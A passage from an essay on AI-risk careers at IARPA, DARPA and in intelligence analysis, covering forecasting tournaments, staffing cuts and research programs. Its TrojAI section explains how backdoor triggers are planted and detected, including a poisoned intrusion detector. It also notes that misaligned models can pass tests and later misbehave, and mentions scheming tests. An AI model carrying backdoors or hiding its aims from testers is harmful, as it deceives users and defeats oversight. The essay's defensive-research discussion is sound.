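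The market was also an unusual way for analysts to work, since they normally write reports. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports with forecasts on matching questions posted to the classified market. Because the reports gave few numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth than these estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

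Mandel (2019) disputed this in the commentary *Too soon to tell*. Readers who were good forecasters also found more accurate forecasts in the reports, so the results may reflect the readers' skill as much as the reports' accuracy. Most questions had three readers or fewer, and 16 had only one. Even if the result holds, it compares two ways of using analysts' knowledge and isn't evidence about amateurs. That may still be the more useful comparison for an agency, which can change how its analysts pool their views more easily than it can replace them with volunteers.

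### What changed inside government

ACE did well as research, but its transition to the agencies was only partly successful. Thousands of analysts used IARPA's crowdsourcing tools between about 2009 and 2019. Matheny told Statecraft that the most enthusiastic users were working on hard questions and wanted to see why colleagues disagreed. If the odds of a conflict in Kashmir rose, for example, they could ask what evidence had changed people's minds. But by 2023 he knew of no similar activity in the US agencies. Britain's intelligence community had one called Cosmic Bazaar, which the American effort had inspired.

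Matheny blamed the decline on the lack of a dedicated budget and of protection from senior officials. While he was building the program, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, and two senior colleagues had protected the research even though they were not sure it would work. Most managers had less reason to protect it, because forecasting tournaments can show that a junior analyst is more accurate than the boss, and few people enjoy having their work graded. Matheny mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's more cynical explanation, that leaders care more about protecting their status than about accuracy, but said he had no good answer himself.

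Secrecy also made prediction markets harder to run, because they need many active traders and a classified market can admit only people with clearances. This problem is specific to markets, and ACE had already shown that agencies could do at least as well by collecting probabilities directly and combining them.

Matheny's later career is perhaps the clearest evidence of how little of ACE's work reached decision-makers. He joined the White House in 2021, six years after ACE ended, and later said he would have loved a tool that showed the likely consequences of an action before officials took it. He described people at the National Security Council making some of the country's most important decisions with too little sleep and little time to read. The savings he had hoped for depend on such people seeing the forecasts and acting on them.

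ACE had more influence within IARPA, where, according to Harbert, it became the model for tournaments on cyberattacks, disease outbreaks, military mobilisation and insider threats. In a tournament on science and technology, about 15,000 people forecast around 1,000 milestones and did significantly better than traditional statistical methods. Matheny also said that a team in the program on disease and unrest was the first to alert US health officials to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, after its software picked up news reports of an unidentified fever.

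The Hybrid Forecasting Competition then tested combinations of people and machines. One team showed volunteers a statistical model's predictions on questions such as the price of petrol in Nairobi, then combined the volunteers' forecasts with the model's, weighting each by past accuracy. Mellers and colleagues report that this method was more accurate than people alone. But Tetlock, who was not competing, said in 2019 that algorithms had a hard time with most of the questions IARPA liked to ask, such as whether the United States would be at war with Iran the following week.

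Matheny's later employers continued the forecasting work outside the agencies. CSET ran a public forecasting site called Foretell, whose successor, INFER, later moved to RAND. In one Foretell contest, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the team of official "top forecasters", so a good record elsewhere did not guarantee success. These sites cannot replace the classified market, because analysts can't post secret questions on them or use secret evidence in their answers.

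It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Matheny. Tetlock had run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s and would probably have continued. But he said the project was very much due to Matheny, and that IARPA's funding was far more lavish than he was used to. Without it, he could hardly have afforded thousands of volunteers and four years of experiments. This supports Matheny's view that a program manager can make a large difference to research, but the fate of the market shows that the manager may have little control over whether anyone uses that research.

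### Forecasting in 2026

In 2023, Mellers and colleagues still doubted that people would soon hand geopolitical forecasting over to algorithms. But in 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and nearly matched professional forecasters in a separate Metaculus comparison.

This makes some of ACE's findings less useful. An agency that wants an accurate forecast no longer has to test thousands of volunteers and wait a year to find the best 2%. AI systems could also run on classified networks and update hundreds of forecasts a day, which would avoid the shortage of traders that hampered the old market.

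The findings on scoring and aggregation should last longer. Metaculus could tell that AI had caught up only because it scored people and machines on the same questions. An agency would have to do the same with its own questions before trusting a model to answer them. The work on extremizing also suggests some caution about combining AI forecasts. Agreement among ten bots trained on similar data and given the same news is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different sources.

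Better forecasters will not make managers more eager to have their own judgments scored. Analysts had a working prediction market that many of them liked, but it declined after it lost leadership's support.

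## What AI risk work can be done at IARPA, DARPA and in intelligence analysis?

A program manager at IARPA or DARPA can fund research on how AI systems fail and how to prevent those failures. An intelligence analyst doesn't fund research, but can influence what the president and other officials believe about AI in other countries. People worried about catastrophic risks can still apply for both kinds of job, although ODNI, which contains IARPA, lost almost half its staff between January 2025 and July 2026.

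### TrojAI

IARPA's clearest example of AI risk research is TrojAI, a program it announced in February 2019. It dealt with trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden changes that make an AI model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could poison the training data of a system that detects network intrusions so that it ignores any traffic carrying a secret marker. The system would pass ordinary tests because the testers would not know which marker to try.

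Most organisations get their models from someone else and cannot check how they were trained, so IARPA wanted methods that work on finished models. Testers from NIST, Sandia National Laboratories and research centres at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon planted triggers in models built for image, text and other tasks. They scored the competing teams' detectors on models hidden from the teams, and NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

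*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find a trojan. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers a model learned during training, without running the model. It is fast and did best on small models when the teams had similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces were too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew.

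Neither method solves the problem for today's large language models. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments and the trigger is a sequence of three, there are 125 trillion possible triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about four years, or about 200,000 years for a sequence of four. Real searches use shortcuts, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or a turn in the conversation, which is harder to search for than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues call these models an unsolved security problem.

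The teams also failed to find a reliable way to remove a trojan without damaging the model. They could weaken the trojan, but nobody could be sure the model was clean afterwards. Unexpectedly, models also turned out to develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. A model that has always seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger.

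TrojAI matters for catastrophic risk because a model with harmful aims of its own could also behave well in tests and badly later. But the TrojAI testers planted the triggers themselves, so they could check every answer. Nobody has a comparable set of models with known hidden aims that arose by accident, and such a model might not have a single trigger to find. The program is therefore better evidence about sabotage than about loss of control. Even for sabotage, its most useful result may be that detectors that work well on small models do not protect large ones.

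### AI safety research at DARPA

DARPA's current program is closer to what AI safety researchers work on. AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation, covers three subjects:

- interpretability, which means working out why a model behaves as it does
- control, which means keeping authority over AI agents even as they become more capable
- adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to attack or trick

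The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a program on these subjects. DARPA (2026) wants the program to complement companies' own research and make it easier for them to invest in these problems. GovSignals, which hosts the program's research forum, says the organisers have since added a fourth subject, AI assurance.

In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes. The organisers had also posted their call for ideas on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* invited each university to submit one response before a first "Pitch Day", describing what it could contribute and signed by its head of research or someone of similar rank. Managers have a lot of influence over a program at this stage because they have yet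 to choose the projects.

DARPA's AIQ program funds research on measuring what AI systems can do. Its grants have supported *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), on the reliability of language models, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), on how to judge AI agents that study other models. Four researchers on the second paper also had support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The program manager's contribution is harder to estimate because a private funder was already willing to pay for some of the same people's work.

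### IARPA's five new programs

IARPA released five AI programs in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, describes them as follows:

| Program | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ARCADE | Help engineers choose components and design electrical circuits |
| COSMIC | Answer intelligence questions using commercial satellite data and public location data |
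| DECIPHER | Work out the meaning of new slang, jargon and coded language |
| LocUS | Find where someone filmed a video from its sounds and images |
| MOVES | Assess neurological conditions from video |

All five are about using AI rather than making it safer, although COSMIC might help analysts follow the construction of data centres abroad. A program manager worried about AI risk would have little reason to choose any of them.

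IARPA (2026) presented the programs as a way to deliver technology to the intelligence agencies faster. This makes it harder to propose something like TrojAI, which started before most agencies had a large language model to protect. But IARPA still invites ideas in applied AI and biotechnology in its current recruitment notice, and a manager could argue that spies and soldiers need AI they can trust.

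### Intelligence analysis

Analysts study what other governments and groups can do and what they intend. An analyst covering a foreign AI program might estimate how many advanced chips the country can obtain, how good its best models are and how its army uses them. They could draw on intercepted messages, reports from human sources, satellite images and published papers. ODNI set up its economic security office, which now contains IARPA, partly because officials wanted better intelligence on new technologies and their supply chains.

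Intelligence analysts write for decision-makers. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, Trent Maul, one of ODNI's deputy directors, oversees the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. Analysts also brief the National Security Council, military commanders and Congress. By convention, analysts do not recommend policies, so their influence comes from being right about the facts and being believed.

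80,000 Hours warned that a mistaken belief in a race can make rivals compete harder, as happened with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. If American leaders believe China is about to overtake them in AI, they may push companies to skip safety tests. An analyst who can show that the American lead is larger than they think removes one reason to hurry. But the analyst might instead find that the lead is smaller, and would have to report that too. Someone who takes the job to slow AI down is therefore in a difficult position, and would be a worse analyst because of that goal.

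An intelligence assessment can affect a decision the next morning, while a research program takes years. But an assessment may also have no effect. President Trump has dismissed intelligence assessments on subjects from North Korea's nuclear policy to Iran's likely response to an attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (July 2026). Because the work is secret, analysts often cannot tell outsiders what they got right, while a program manager can point to published papers and working tools.

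### How ODNI and IARPA have changed

ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a plan, ODNI 2.0, to cut the workforce by nearly half. The office had about 1,300 employees by mid-June 2026, and in July congressional aides said little more than half the original workforce remained. Bill Pulte, who briefly ran the office after Gabbard left, completed a fourth round of layoffs on 26 July. MeriTalk reports that Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a limit of 650 full-time staff.

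These figures overstate the loss to American intelligence as a whole. Much of ODNI's workforce is on loan from the CIA and other agencies, and most of those who left in June and July returned to their home agencies. But the cuts fell heavily on work that matters for catastrophic risks. Gabbard's plan moved functions of the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center into other parts of ODNI, including the National Intelligence Council. About 20 people have since left the council or lost their posts, among them the senior officers for China and Russia. When a senator urged Jay Clayton to bring the biosecurity centre back, Clayton would not commit to doing so.

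Russell Miller became IARPA's director in December 2025. His deputy, Jack Cooper, is a former program manager, and both research offices listed on IARPA's *Leadership* page have acting directors. They all work under Ricky Gill, a lawyer and former White House official who heads the economic security office. IARPA does not publish its budget or staff numbers, and the exact size of ODNI's workforce is classified, so outsiders can't tell what share of the cuts fell on IARPA.

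DARPA is part of the Defense Department, so the ODNI cuts do not apply to it. It spends about $4 billion a year, according to *The US AI policy landscape*. As of late 2026, DARPA has a public budget and an AI safety program, while IARPA's recent programs are mostly about applying AI.

### What a program manager needs to apply

IARPA's program manager jobs are open to all US citizens living in the country, according to ODNI's 2026 notice. Applicants need an advanced degree in a technical field and must be able to get a top secret clearance with access to the most closely held material. They must also propose a research program in two pages. Terms last three to five years, though another version of the notice offers two years with a possible third.

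The pitch follows a shortened list of Heilmeier questions that leaves out the question about risks and Matheny's additions about theft and misuse. IARPA may still ask about these before it approves a program, but an applicant can now get the job without having thought about them.

Applicants must also write four short essays without using AI. One essay must explain how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. This will put off some otherwise good candidates, but someone who cares about AI safety can answer honestly, because the AI Action Plan is one of those priorities and calls for research on interpretability and control.

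The experience requirements may be a bigger obstacle. Matheny described typical program managers as scientists in their thirties with a few years of laboratory experience, but the notice requires extensive knowledge of the intelligence agencies and familiarity with government research contracting rules, which few people learn in a laboratory. Getting a clearance can also take more than a year, so 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* suggests applying at least nine months before the intended start.

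### The contractor route

Contract work is one way to get that experience. A single program can involve many people outside government, as TrojAI did. Taylor Kulp-McDowall, the second author of TrojAI's final report, was a technical adviser at IARPA, a support post like the one Rahmer started in. These advisers help the manager plan the research and follow the teams' progress. They see how pitches succeed and how contracts work, but the manager makes the decisions.

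Scientists at national laboratories and university research centres can join the testing instead. They built the hidden models for TrojAI and analysed why detectors failed, which is useful training for anyone who wants to evaluate AI. Others worked on competing teams at universities such as Purdue and companies such as Peraton. Since most of IARPA's research is unclassified, a researcher can often join a team without a clearance.

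80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* also recommends working at contractors such as RAND, and notes that people commonly move between them and government. Contractors can do valuable work without becoming officials. But the argument that one can multiply one's impact depends on deciding what gets funded, and a contractor eventually has to get a manager's job to do that.

### Could the work do more harm than good?

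Research on reliability may speed up military AI, because better AI is useful to soldiers and spies. This is part of the purpose of DARPA's AI Forge program. Its hypothesis, according to the program's page, is that such research can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster.

Whether this research does harm depends on what the agencies would do without it. If they are holding back because they don't trust their models, a reliability program brings deployment forward. If they would deploy the models anyway, it makes a dangerous system less likely to fail. Recent evidence fits the second case better. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach, adding "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Federal departments also spent about $11 billion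 on autonomous military applications in 2024. A single research program is unlikely to speed up deployment much.

This defence doesn't apply to every program. Finding backdoors mostly helps people who want to use a model safely, but a better targeting system helps its owner to attack. A manager can refuse to propose programs that help with attacks, but when terms last only a few years, a successor may inherit a safety program and take it in another direction.

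A safety program can also give false reassurance. 80,000 Hours warns people in government against giving the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't. An agency could cite its work with AI Forge as a reason to trust its models before the program has found anything. TrojAI avoided this by publishing its failures. Its final report told agencies that they could not be certain of removing a trojan and should not rely on any single safeguard.

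### Would another employer offer more influence?

AI companies have the most advanced models, and outsiders often have to wait for access. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in June 2020, but TrojAI could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. A safety researcher at a leading company can study a model before its release and may be able to change how the company trains it, but the company has a commercial interest in what the researcher finds. A government program can pay for tests that several companies would use, and it can publish results that none of them would want to advertise.

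IARPA's slowness is a more serious problem. TrojAI's final report came almost seven years after the program was announced, and by then its older detection methods did not work on the models that mattered most. Someone who applies now might wait a year for a clearance, then run a program for three to five years, and get the main results around 2031. 80,000 Hours advises people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years to choose jobs that let them start working on AI sooner.

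Other parts of government can act faster. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of AI chips. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and is helping with AI Forge. White House staff can affect an executive order within days, but they work long hours and their jobs often end with the administration.

80,000 Hours now treats research agencies as a small part of a much larger field. Its November 2025 article recommends the White House, Congress, federal departments, large state governments and think tanks. It counts the intelligence agencies among its five most promising federal employers, and mentions DARPA as an example of how government money can steer technology. The article also names the Defense Department as especially promising, but the organisation's newer career review warns of "significant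 potential for harm" there and says 80,000 Hours has recommended few of the department's jobs. The same review advises against starting in a low-level civil service post, because promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time. Program managers avoid that problem because they have a budget from the start.

There are still good reasons to work in intelligence, particularly for people already there. Clayton now runs the White House's AI portfolio as well as ODNI, and in November 2026 he also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). An ODNI official who understands AI therefore works for someone with far more say over AI policy than earlier intelligence directors had.

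The AI Action Plan also called for a standard for how intelligence agencies check that their AI is reliable. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from the evaluation company Apollo Research, proposes including tests for scheming, which means a model secretly pursuing aims its users did not give it. Officials could add such tests to the procedures they already use for new equipment, without waiting for a research program to finish.

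Staff who leave may find it hard to return. They have clearances and their colleagues' trust, which a newcomer would need years to gain. When COVID-19 arrived, officials turned to people who had long worked on biosecurity. A serious AI incident could create the same demand for people who know both the technology and the agencies, and ODNI now has fewer of them.
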